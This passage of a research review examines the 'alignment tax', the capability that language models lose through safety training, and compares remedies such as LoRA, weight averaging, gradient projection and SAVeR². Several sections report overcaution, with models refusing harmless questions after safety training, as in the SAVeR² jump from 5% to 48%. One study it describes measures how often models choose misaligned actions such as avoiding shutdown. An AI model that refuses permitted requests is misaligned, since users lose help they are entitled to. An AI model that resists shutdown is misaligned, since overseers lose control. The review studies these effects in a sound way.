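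The bonuses for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also call for caution. Before safety training, this model scored 50.7% on GPQA, slightly less than the 4-billion model. After training with each of six safety methods, it scored 7 to 11 points higher. Such a uniform jump suggests that something other than reasoning ability, perhaps the format of the answers, had held the original score down. Without GPQA, the results for this model range from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.0. The bonus nearly disappears, though the tax still shrinks between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models.

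Some of the bonuses also came without any gain in safety. Lee and colleagues averaged the rates of harmful answers on three tests with the rate of over-refusal on a fourth, so a lower figure is better. SafeChain and ThinkSafe gave the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model almost the same alignment bonus, but SafeChain raised this figure from 19.6% to 29.4%, while ThinkSafe reduced it to 4.5%.

Another of their experiments shows that the tax from the same safety data can differ greatly between two models of similar size, depending on how well the data matches each model. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill on safety examples that the other had written. Both lost reasoning ability. Qwen3 lost 22.6 points, compared with 0.5 when it trained on its own examples.

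None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters, and larger reasoning models can lose far more capability. In the Safety Tax experiment, training all of a 32-billion-parameter model's weights on DirectRefusal lowered its average score by about 31 points.

### Keeping safety during later fine-tuning

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) also compares Llama and Qwen models, but it addresses a different problem. Companies often fine-tune a safety-trained model for a particular job, which can weaken its safety even if the new data is harmless. The paper measures how much capability a model loses when the fine-tuning is designed to prevent this. Because the baseline is the same model with ordinary fine-tuning for the job, the loss isn't an alignment tax in the strict sense.

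They tested SafeLoRA, a variant of LoRA that first subtracts the pretrained model's weights from the safety-trained model's to find the directions in which earlier training moved the weights. Where the changes from new fine-tuning depart too far from those directions, SafeLoRA adjusts the changes to fit.

The team fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on four tasks: school mathematics, two sets of science questions, and yes-or-no questions about a passage. For each model and task, they tried several settings and saved a version after each of five passes through the data. They then compared the most accurate LoRA version with the most accurate SafeLoRA version and the safest SafeLoRA version. The table gives the average loss of accuracy over the four tasks, in percentage points, calculated from their results.

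| Model | Loss with the most accurate SafeLoRA version | Loss with the safest SafeLoRA version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama 8B | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 4B | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 8B | −0.8 | 4.1 |

In the Llama models, SafeLoRA did not beat ordinary LoRA on any task. In the Qwen models, the results were mixed. On the mathematics task, the most accurate SafeLoRA versions beat LoRA by 6.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 4.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, and were also safer. But on one of the science tasks, SafeLoRA made the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model both less accurate and more harmful.

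In the Llama results, the larger model loses less than the smaller one with the most accurate version of SafeLoRA, but more with the safest version. A study that reported only one version could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about size from a study that reported the other. With the safest version, the larger model loses 7.1 points, mostly because it was 18.7 points less accurate than LoRA on the mathematics task. SafeLoRA itself may not account for the whole loss, because the safest version may also have had different training settings or fewer passes through the data.

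### Frontier models

There is very little public evidence of how much capability the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 lose through safety training. The clearest evidence would be capability scores for the same model trained with and without safety data. Developers can train such pairs. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained some models on helpfulness data alone and others on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. But the benchmark results in Bai and colleagues' paper compare the second kind of model with pretrained models, so they don't isolate the effect of the harmlessness data.

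Published research has not filled the gap. Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews the evidence on how alignment changes with scale, but for the link between model size and the alignment tax, its summary table cites only Anthropic's two early papers and a study of forgetting. Canale says he makes no claim about current frontier models. The largest model in any of the comparisons above is still GPT-3, from 2020.

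Some developers also keep the sizes of their models secret. Even if they published scores from before and after safety training, outsiders couldn't plot the tax against model size for those models.

### Size across families and training recipes

Canale found that most studies of scale compare two to five sizes, or mix models from different families. He found none that directly measured how the effort or capability needed to reach a fixed level of safety changes with size. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, he measured part of this, namely the computing needed to correct particular faults. He fitted curves of the form

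burden = a × N^α

where N stands for the model's size or capability, a is a constant, and α says how fast the burden grows. For false answers α was −0.05, so the computing needed hardly changed with size. For risky statements about how the model would behave it was 0.48, which means that a tenfold increase in N roughly triples the computing. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) the data could not settle whether the burden grows more slowly than the model. These figures describe the cost of training and not lost capability, but they show that even within one family the effect of size can depend on which fault the training is meant to correct.

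Two other studies use "tax" for quantities that are not capability losses, and they reach different conclusions about the effect of model size. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measures how much post-training widens the gap between a model's uncertainty and that of professional writers. On measures including the probability the model assigns to a text, this increase is smaller in larger models within the OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Gemma-3 families. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often models refuse survey questions on sensitive topics than on harmless ones. Across 17 models from several families, they found a correlation of only 0.17 between size and this excess refusal, and concluded that it depends on the training recipe rather than model size.

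Seventeen models are too few to support that conclusion. By a standard approximation, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Mixing model families can also hide a trend within each family. If the tax falls with size in two families but is much higher overall in one, a large model from that family can lose more capability than a small model from the other.

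The results for Qwen3 suggest that size may help predict the tax when the model family and training method stay the same. But size alone does not predict it. With SafeChain, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 2.6 points and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama lost 3.6, in the same laboratory and on the same tests. The claim that large models have no tax is therefore incomplete without the family and training method, and nobody has yet shown that a trend in one family holds in another.

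## Does the tax depend on the training method?

The alignment tax depends heavily on the training method. The reasoning model s1.1-7B lost 39 points of capability when it trained on DirectRefusal, but 9 when it trained on a version of the same data that it had first put into its own words. The tax also varies within a single method, because a developer can stop the training early, weaken it or mix in other data.

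### One method, many taxes

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked the tax during training. They taught OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions and used that version as the baseline. They then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, the model wrote several answers to every prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and they trained the language model on the selected answers.

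As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Its commonsense scores rose and then fell, so a commonsense test early in training would have shown an alignment bonus, while a later one would have shown a smaller bonus or a tax.

Their remedy, model averaging, needs no further training. It blends the weights from before and after RLHF:

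blended weight = (1 − a) × weight before + a × weight after

Averaging with a = 0 gives the old model, and a = 1 gives the fully trained one. Each value in between gives a model with its own reward and capability scores, so varying a traces a curve. Lin and colleagues drew similar curves for early stopping, LoRA and penalties on moving the weights too far. Every method reduced the tax but also lowered the reward somewhat. Averaging gave the best combinations of reward and capability in nearly all cases.

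Sun and colleagues later included averaging in their comparisons, and their scores show its drawback. The table compares ordinary supervised fine-tuning with an average of the weights before and after that training. The safety gain is the rise in safe answers on StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests, and the tax is the loss on IFEval, both in points.

| Model | Safety gain: fine-tuned | Safety gain: averaged | Tax: fine-tuned | Tax: averaged |
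|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.7 | 21.8 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.7 | 20.8 | 10.2 | 3.3 |

In both models, averaging kept about half the safety gain and roughly a third of the tax. That is a better trade-off than halving both, but a developer who needs the full safety gain cannot use averaging.

The tax also depends on the mix of training data. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, combined 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones. Adding more general data reduced both the capability loss and the safety gain. The choice of general data also mattered, and of the three collections they tried, the one with the largest safety gain also had the largest capability loss.

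These curves need not be smooth. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to process financial filings, using DPO with an added imitation term. This was not safety training, but it shows how a loss can build up. Yuan tracked the model's scores on three tasks as it increasingly favoured the preferred answers. Scores fell by 0.6 and 3.5 points on two tasks and by 30 points on the third. Most of the 30-point drop occurred in one fairly early stretch of training that included a temporary breakdown in the format of the answers.

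### Two results for SafeChain

Two teams trained reasoning models on the SafeChain dataset and reached opposite conclusions, though their experiments differed in several ways. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), who built the dataset, reported in *SafeChain* that training on it preserved reasoning ability and sometimes improved it. Huang and colleagues found losses on every test in the Safety Tax experiment and said their result contradicted the earlier one.

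| | Jiang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B and 8B | s1.1-32B, DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B |
| Safety examples | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests | Harmful and harmless, in plain and in disguised wording | Harmful only, in plain wording |
| Training | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning of all weights, five passes |
| Capability tests | Three of mathematics, three of programming | Two of mathematics, one of science |

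The next table gives the tax on each of Jiang and colleagues' tests, calculated from their published scores. MBPP, like HumanEval, has short programming tasks, and LiveCodeBench has harder ones.

| Test | Tax, 7B model | Tax, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | −0.2 | 3.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | −26.6 |
| HumanEval | −24.4 | −9.8 |
| MBPP | −10.8 | −1.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.3 | −0.1 |
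| Average | −4.6 | −5.8 |

Most of the bonus in the averages is doubtful. Jiang and colleagues also trained both models on the same requests with GPT-3.5 answers, which contain no long reasoning. That training damaged the 7B model's programming, since its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. Yet its HumanEval score rose from 39.0% to 62.2%, almost as much as with SafeChain. The starting HumanEval score was probably too low because of how the team ran the test, since Sun, Liu and colleagues measured 89.6% for the same model before any safety training.

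The 8B model's gain on AIME amounts to eight problems out of thirty. Without AIME, HumanEval and MBPP, the average tax is 0.3 points for the 7B model and 1.1 for the 8B model. Lee and colleagues trained the same two models on SafeChain with LoRA and found almost no change in the 7B model and a loss of 3.6 points in the 8B model. It is therefore fair to describe capability as "preserved" in most of these results, but not as "improved".

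The two teams' results still disagree, because s1.1-32B lost 7 points on average and LIMO32B lost 8 on GPQA. But the third model in the Safety Tax experiment, DeepSeek32B, lost only 1. It belongs to the same DeepSeek-R1-Distill family as Jiang and colleagues' models, so the size of the loss correlates more closely with the model family than with the team. A 70-billion-parameter model from that family wrote the SafeChain answers, and Huang and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek32B may have lost less because the data resembled what it would have written anyway.

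The harmless requests in Jiang and colleagues' data are a more likely explanation for the difference than the amount of data. They give a model practice in answering as well as refusing, and Huang and colleagues' subset left them out. The amount of data cannot explain the difference by itself, because Jiang and colleagues used forty times as many examples as Huang and colleagues and found smaller losses, whereas Xie and colleagues found that s1.1-7B lost more reasoning ability as they added safety examples. Jiang's and Huang's experiments differed in their models, requests and number of examples, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributed. Training s1.1-32B on all 40,000 examples would help separate these effects.

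SafeChain's low tax also came with little improvement in safety. The 7B model's share of safe answers on StrongREJECT rose from 36% to 53% with SafeChain, compared with 95% when the answers came from GPT-3.5.

### LoRA

The weights that LoRA adds act as a correction to the original ones, which stay fixed. For one matrix of weights W, the new matrix is

W′ = W + s × B × A

Here s is a fixed scale, B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their shared dimension, the rank, limits how complex the correction can be. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 1 trains 8,192.

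In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal, the dataset that led to the largest losses in the Safety Tax experiment. They then tested the models on competition mathematics, science and programming. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their reasoning scores stayed close to those of the original models. The 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on programming and the 8-billion one slightly lower on AIME, but the 7-billion one improved on every reasoning test.

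A rank of 1 was enough, and correcting only sixteen layers in the middle of the network often worked as well. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured safety on direct harmful questions and left out jailbreaks, which are harder to resist.

Mou and colleagues trained instruct versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. With full fine-tuning, the average loss on MMLU, MATH-500 and HumanEval was 5.1 points for Qwen and about 20 points each for Llama and Mistral. With LoRA, it was below 1 point for all three. The LoRA models were somewhat less safe, though. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, 7.8% of attacks succeeded against Qwen after LoRA, compared with 0.05% after full fine-tuning.

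Over-refusal may explain much of the drop in scores that LoRA avoided here. After full fine-tuning, Llama's MMLU score fell from 54.5% to 9.3%. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score of 9% means the model often gave no usable answer. Mou and colleagues read some of the responses and found that the models frequently refused harmless questions.

They also compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and concluded that DPO improves safety less and reduces capability less. Their full fine-tuning results support this for Qwen and Llama. On Mistral, DPO reduced capability more, by an average of 28 points compared with 20 for supervised fine-tuning.

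Developers usually repeat safety training because new jailbreaks keep appearing. Mou and colleagues simulated this by adding their jailbreak examples in three rounds. With full-weight DPO, Llama's MMLU score fell from 54.5% to 53.3%, then 52.9%, then 44.7%. With LoRA and supervised fine-tuning, the score was still 53.7% after the third round, and the model resisted more attacks.

Sun and colleagues trained the same Qwen and Llama models on 10,000 safety examples and found a larger average loss with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. When they followed supervised fine-tuning with DPO, Qwen's average loss over six tests was 14.1 points with LoRA and 5.1 with full fine-tuning.

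The choice of tests may account for part of this difference. The two teams nearly agree on MMLU, where supervised fine-tuning with LoRA lowered Qwen's score by 1 point in one study and 2 in the other. The largest losses in Sun and colleagues' results are on IFEval, which Mou and colleagues did not use. Xue and Mirzasoleiman likewise found that LoRA failed to preserve the ability to follow instructions. LoRA may therefore protect knowledge and mathematics better than it protects the ability to follow detailed instructions. However, Qwen's score on Mou and colleagues' test of open-ended conversation hardly changed. LoRA also appears to cause small losses in the two papers that recommend it and large losses in the one that treats it as a rival method.

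### Gradient projection

Each training step uses the gradient to move a model's weights in the direction that most reduces its errors on the current examples. Part of a step that makes the model safer may also make it worse at something else. Sun and colleagues' method, orthogonal gradient projection, removes that part.

It first computes gradients on a few hundred general examples and turns them into a set of perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length one. It then subtracts from the safety gradient g whatever lies along those directions:

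corrected gradient = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂ − …

If the safety gradient g is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is (1, 0), the method removes the first component and keeps the second, so the corrected gradient is (0, 4). The protected directions go out of date as the weights change, so the method recomputes them every few steps.

Sun and colleagues tested projection on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. With projection, the average tax over six general tests fell from 5.1 points to 1.9 for Qwen and from 6.3 to 1.4 for Llama. For Qwen, projection slightly raised the share of safe answers on StrongREJECT (from 95.5% to 97.1%) and slightly lowered the score on WildChat, another safety test (from 65.8 to 63.6). This is stronger evidence than most that the method itself changes the tax, because the two versions of Qwen were about equally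 safe.

Projection mainly protects the abilities covered by the general examples that the developer chooses. Ordinary DPO lowered Qwen's score on the factual questions in SimpleQA from 3.3% to 1.6%. With projection, the score was 3.2% when the general examples were about truthfulness, but only 1.9% when they were about helpfulness. Computing the extra gradients also lengthened supervised fine-tuning from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

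### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues changed the training data but not the training procedure. They suspected that safety examples damage reasoning because they are written by people or other models, in a style unlike that of the model being trained. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement, has the model restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. A filter rejects restatements that exceed 5,000 tokens or comment on the task instead of doing it, and keeps the original text in those cases.

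The model s1.1-7B was trained on three datasets, each in both forms. The baseline reasoning model averaged 57.8% on four capability tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of the requests in three safety tests.

| Dataset | Tax: original | Tax: restated | Safe answers: original | Safe answers: restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 39.2 | 9.1 | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 17.0 | 13.7 | 98.4% | 98.1% |
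| R1-ACT | 36.7 | 15.5 | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Restating the data lowered the tax in all three cases with little loss of safety. It is less certain that the familiar style explains this, as the team proposes. Every DirectRefusal example contains the same line of reasoning, and a model's restated versions are likely to be longer and more varied, so the improvement could come from that variety instead. R1-ACT is better evidence for the team's explanation, because its examples already contained proper reasoning and the tax still fell by more than half. Xie and colleagues also found that reasoning scores rose as they increased the proportion of restated examples.

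Even the lowest of these taxes is 9 points, so a mismatch in style cannot be the whole cause. Some of the rest may come from training for longer than necessary, since ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests reliably.

### Reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues left open whether reinforcement learning would also reduce reasoning ability, as supervised fine-tuning had. Sun, Liu and colleagues published evidence on this in 2026. Their method, SAVeR², builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes the better ones more likely.

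SAVeR² first fine-tunes the model on 100 examples of reasoning about safety. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a second language model grades each response to a harmful request on four points:

- whether the reasoning considers if the request is safe
- whether the whole response is free of harmful content
- whether the answer agrees with the reasoning
- whether the answer offers something useful, such as a safe alternative

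The model trains on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems at the same time. When the safety gradient points against the reasoning gradient, SAVeR² removes the conflicting part. Unlike the method described above, it leaves the safety gradient unchanged when the two agree.

The tests covered mathematics, programming and general knowledge. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the average tax was −1.5, 0.7 and −0.5 points, and the average safety score rose by 52, 49 and 28 points. The team also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 but reported only one capability result for it, a loss of 1.3 points on MMLU.

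Sun, Liu and colleagues describe this as effectively eliminating the tax. The averages support this claim fairly well, although the 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench. But SAVeR² also trains the models on reasoning problems, so the small bonuses may come from that training. Without those problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 3.6 points lower on LiveCodeBench.

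The same tests include simpler forms of reinforcement learning. GRPO with a single safety reward lowered the three models' scores by 1.7, 3.7 and 0.9 points, while supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered them by 2.5, 4.0 and 4.7. Another reinforcement learning method, Alpha-Align, lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 9 points. Reinforcement learning can have a lower tax than supervised fine-tuning, but it doesn't always.

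SAVeR² had a much larger side effect on a different test, which used harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 5% of these requests before safety training and 48% after SAVeR². Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced this to 22% but also made the model slightly less safe. This model's average tax of 0.7 points does not include over-refusal, because it was measured on mathematics and programming problems, which do not look dangerous.

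*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) tested reinforcement learning on a model with little safety to begin with, a version of Llama-3.1-8B altered to stop it refusing requests. The reward was based on 167 questions about whether a response is helpful, honest and harmless, and a response that failed on harmlessness could not earn a high reward. All the training prompts were harmful. Successful attacks fell by up to 68.7%, while accuracy on school mathematics, commonsense and science questions held steady or rose. Training lasted only 100 updates, which may have limited any loss of capability.

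### Safety-related text in pretraining

All the methods so far change a model after pretraining. Tice and colleagues instead added text about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data, making up about 1% of the total. To measure the benefit, they described a situation to the model and offered it two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. The model pretrained without the extra text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with it. After both models received the same fine-tuning and DPO, and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34% and 9%.

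The average tax was 4 points when the team included the text throughout pretraining, and 2 points when they added it only in the last tenth of training or in a short extra stage at the end. Both late versions kept most of the benefit. The effect of timing varied by benchmark. Adding the text late lowered ARC Easy scores by 2 points instead of 11, but MMLU scores by 6 instead of 2. The team ran each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

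These results do not show how the models respond to harmful requests. Choosing the better of two described actions is different from refusing to help with a crime, and a developer would probably want a safe model to do both.

### The remedies side by side

The table compares the remedies. "Ordinary" means the same training without the remedy: full fine-tuning for LoRA, unaltered data for restatement, and GRPO with one safety reward for SAVeR². Safety is the percentage of safe responses or the study's own average safety score, and higher is better. The tax is the average over each study's capability tests, in points. "Graph" means the source plots the result.

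| Remedy and source | Model | Baseline | Safety: before → ordinary → remedy | Tax: ordinary → remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging, Lin and colleagues | OpenLLaMA-3B | Instruction-tuned model | Graph (reward) | Graph |
| Weight averaging, Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Instruct model | 44.8 → 90.5 → 66.7 | 3.3 → 1.5 |
| LoRA, Xue and Mirzasoleiman | R1-Distill 7B, 8B, 14B | Reasoning model | Graph | Graph |
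| LoRA, Mou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Instruct model | 60.0 → 100.0 → 92.2 | 5.1 → 0.6 |
| LoRA, Mou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct model | 81.7 → 100.0 → 99.6 | 20.2 → 0.5 |
| LoRA, Mou and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Instruct model | 43.3 → 100.0 → 92.9 | 20.5 → 0.3 |
| LoRA, Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Instruct model | 44.8 → 90.5 → 95.5 | 3.3 → 4.5 |
| Gradient projection, Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO | Instruct model | 44.8 → 95.5 → 97.1 | 5.1 → 1.9 |
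| Gradient projection, Sun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, with DPO | Instruct model | 56.6 → 99.9 → 94.5 | 6.3 → 1.4 |
| Restated DirectRefusal, Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Reasoning model | 38.3 → 99.5 → 96.3 | 39.2 → 9.1 |
| SAVeR², Sun, Liu and colleagues | R1-Distill 1.5B | Reasoning model | 31.0 → 79.2 → 82.7 | 1.7 → −1.5 |
| SAVeR², Sun, Liu and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B | Reasoning model | 44.0 → 78.7 → 92.8 | 3.7 → 0.7 |
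| SAVeR², Sun, Liu and colleagues | R1-Distill 14B | Reasoning model | 65.8 → 82.1 → 94.3 | 0.9 → −0.5 |
| SAVeR², Sun, Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 671B | Reasoning model | 94.6 → not reported → 98.8 | Not reported → 1.3 (MMLU only) |
| Question-based reward, Dineen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Uncensored model | Up to 68.7% fewer successful attacks | Graph |
| Text in pretraining, Tice and colleagues | 6.9B | Same model without the text | 66 (without the text) → 91 (with it) | 4 (no ordinary version) |

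Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because each study chose its own tests and safety data. LoRA's tax of 0.3 points on Mistral and SAVeR²'s 0.7 on a DeepSeek model do not show that LoRA has the lower tax in general. In every row with two figures, the remedy lowered the tax, except in Sun and colleagues' test of LoRA. Several remedies, weight averaging most of all, also reduced the safety gain, which accounts for part of their lower tax.

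The lowest known tax may also keep changing as researchers automate the search for better methods. Chen and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. The agents typically needed less than a working day to find methods that removed much of the problem and largely preserved general capability. These methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the same benchmarks, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had worked with.

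## Does the tax depend on the task, the language or the kind of ability tested?

The same training can lower a model's score on one test and raise it on another. Lin and colleagues saw commonsense scores rise while reading comprehension scores fell. Later studies have found similar splits between mathematics and truthfulness, between languages, and between two ways of asking the same question. Some effects of training don't appear in accuracy scores.

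### Gains and losses in one model

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, developed a way to adjust the strength of preference training after it has finished. They fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on conversations, then added one layer to each model and trained only that layer, using DPO on data that favours helpful, honest and harmless answers. Safety was therefore only part of the training's aim.

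Before choosing each token, a model gives every possible token a score. The method calculates these scores with and without the extra layer and combines them:

combined score = λ × score with the layer + (1 − λ) × score without it

At λ = 0 this is the model before preference training, and at λ = 1 it is the trained model. At λ = 2 the layer's effect doubles, so if the layer raises a token's score from 3 to 4 at λ = 1, the combined score at λ = 2 is 5. Nobody trained a model to that point, so results at λ = 2 come from an exaggerated version of the trained model.

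The table gives the tax in percentage points, calculated from the published scores with λ = 0 as the baseline. TruthfulQA has questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, and CMMLU is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU.

| Test | Llama, λ = 1 | Llama, λ = 2 | Qwen, λ = 1 | Qwen, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −3.6 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 16.7 |
| TruthfulQA | −2.6 | −6.8 | −2.1 | −4.7 |
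| MMLU | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| CMMLU | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

At λ = 1, Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 82.2% to 72.7% while its TruthfulQA score rose from 56.4% to 58.4%. Llama improved on all four tests. At λ = 2, Qwen's GSM8K score fell to 65.5%, and Llama's dropped from 57.0% to 54.7%. Measuring the tax at λ = 2 would therefore show a loss of mathematical ability in both models, even though the Llama model that the training produced, at λ = 1, had gained some.

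Zhu and colleagues think TruthfulQA scores rose because the preference data rewards honesty. If so, TruthfulQA partly measures what the training was meant to achieve, so the gain is more an intended benefit than a side effect. Leaving TruthfulQA out raises Qwen's average tax at λ = 1 from 2.3 points to 3.7.

The same Qwen model also got better at answering an opening question but worse at answering a follow-up. On MT-Bench, a test of two-question conversations marked out of ten, its score for the first question rose from 7.4 to 8.2 at λ = 1, while its score for the second fell from 7.0 to 6.7, and to 5.6 at λ = 2. In one example, the model solved a logic puzzle about coloured cars in a car park, but when it was then asked to list the car colours from last to first, it ignored the puzzle and listed popular car colours.

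Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss at λ = 1 to the preference data, which contains no follow-up questions. The loss disappeared when they trained the model more on longer conversations before the preference training. But ordinary DPO on all the weights, with the same preference data, had raised the follow-up score to 7.8. The data alone therefore can't explain the loss, and training only one added layer probably contributed.

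### Harmless requests in six languages

Mathematics tests can miss over-refusal, as they did with SAVeR². *Who Pays More for Safety?* measures over-refusal on requests likely to provoke it. It uses harmless prompts that look sensitive, drawn from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. A typical XSTest prompt is about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. With translations into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, the full set has 1,800 prompts, 300 in each language including English.

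The team compared each of four models with a version of it that had its refusal behaviour removed. GPT-5-mini judged which answer in each pair was more helpful, reading the pair in both orders. The "safety cost" is the win rate of the version without refusals, so a value above 50% means the safety-trained version was judged less helpful. The table shows this win rate in per cent, averaged over the three collections. Qwen3 ran with its long reasoning switched off.

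| Language | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 51.9 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 44.1 |
| Korean | 53.9 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 43.8 |
| Thai | 48.9 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 45.0 |

In Qwen2.5 and Gemma, the tax is 6 to 21 points higher in each of the five other languages than in English. The team concluded that people who use other languages consistently bear a higher tax than English speakers, but "consistently" is too strong for the other two models. In Llama, the tax is slightly lower in Thai than in English. The team attributes this to Thai being the only one of the five that Llama officially supports, but the tax is lower still in Chinese, which Llama doesn't officially support.

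Qwen3's alignment tax is highest in English. The researchers argue that its safety training fails to take effect in other languages, which would leave answers in those languages more helpful but less safe. Their safety test gives this explanation little support. Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful prompts in both English and Thai, and to only 3.5% in Chinese.

The word "cost" is also misleading for Qwen2.5 and Gemma. All their win rates are below 50%, so the judge preferred the safety-trained version in every language, though by a smaller margin outside English. However, the comparison may make safety training look better than it is, because removing the refusal behaviour seems to have done some damage itself. Gemma's version without refusals scored 2.5 to 4.8 points lower than the original on ordinary tests in these languages.

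Much of the difference between languages did not come from refusals. On the Korean version of XSTest, Qwen2.5 refused 9 of 100 requests and its counterpart refused 8, while in English they refused 9 and 7. Yet the counterpart won 52% of the comparisons in Korean and 34.5% in English. When both versions answered and the judge preferred one, the most common reasons were more practical advice and fuller coverage. Counting refusals would not have captured this loss. Refusals explained far more of the loss on OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts come closest to being harmful.

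The team checked both the baseline and the judge. Removing the refusal behaviour lowered scores on ordinary tests by about the same amount in English as in other languages, so the removal is unlikely to have created the gaps, meaning the extra tax outside English. On 300 everyday instructions, Gemma's gap was 6.2 points, compared with 19.3 originally, and Qwen2.5's disappeared, so about a third of Gemma's gap is unrelated to sensitive-looking requests. When the team compared only answers of similar length, the gaps narrowed to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese picked the same winner as the judge in 88–93% of the comparisons where neither called a tie.

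In another check, the team trained two models from the pretrained Qwen3-8B on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One also trained on another 20,000 ordinary instructions, and the other on 20,000 safety examples in English. This is a cleaner test than most in the literature because the models differ only in those 20,000 examples. The model without safety training won 57.9% of comparisons in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai.

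That resembles the result for Qwen3-32B, which suggests that removing the refusal behaviour did not distort that result much. But this check covers the family where the tax is highest in English, and safety data written only in English would make that outcome likely anyway. The team has no such pair for Gemma or Qwen2.5, the models behind its main conclusion.

### Grammar in 101 languages

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested a more basic ability, telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They used 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. They compared pretrained models with versions that had completed all later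 training, which includes more than safety training.

For the largest model in each of six families, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, from 81.9% to 78.3%. The next table groups the languages by how much text in them exists on the web. The last column, calculated from the group averages, is the loss as a share of what the model scored above guessing:

share lost = (before − after) / (before − 50)

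| Amount of web text | Languages | Before | After | Tax in points | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 7 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 3.3 | 7% |
| Large | 38 | 93.9 | 89.9 | 3.9 | 9% |
| Medium | 20 | 83.2 | 79.0 | 4.2 | 13% |
| Small or none | 36 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 2.8 | 18% |

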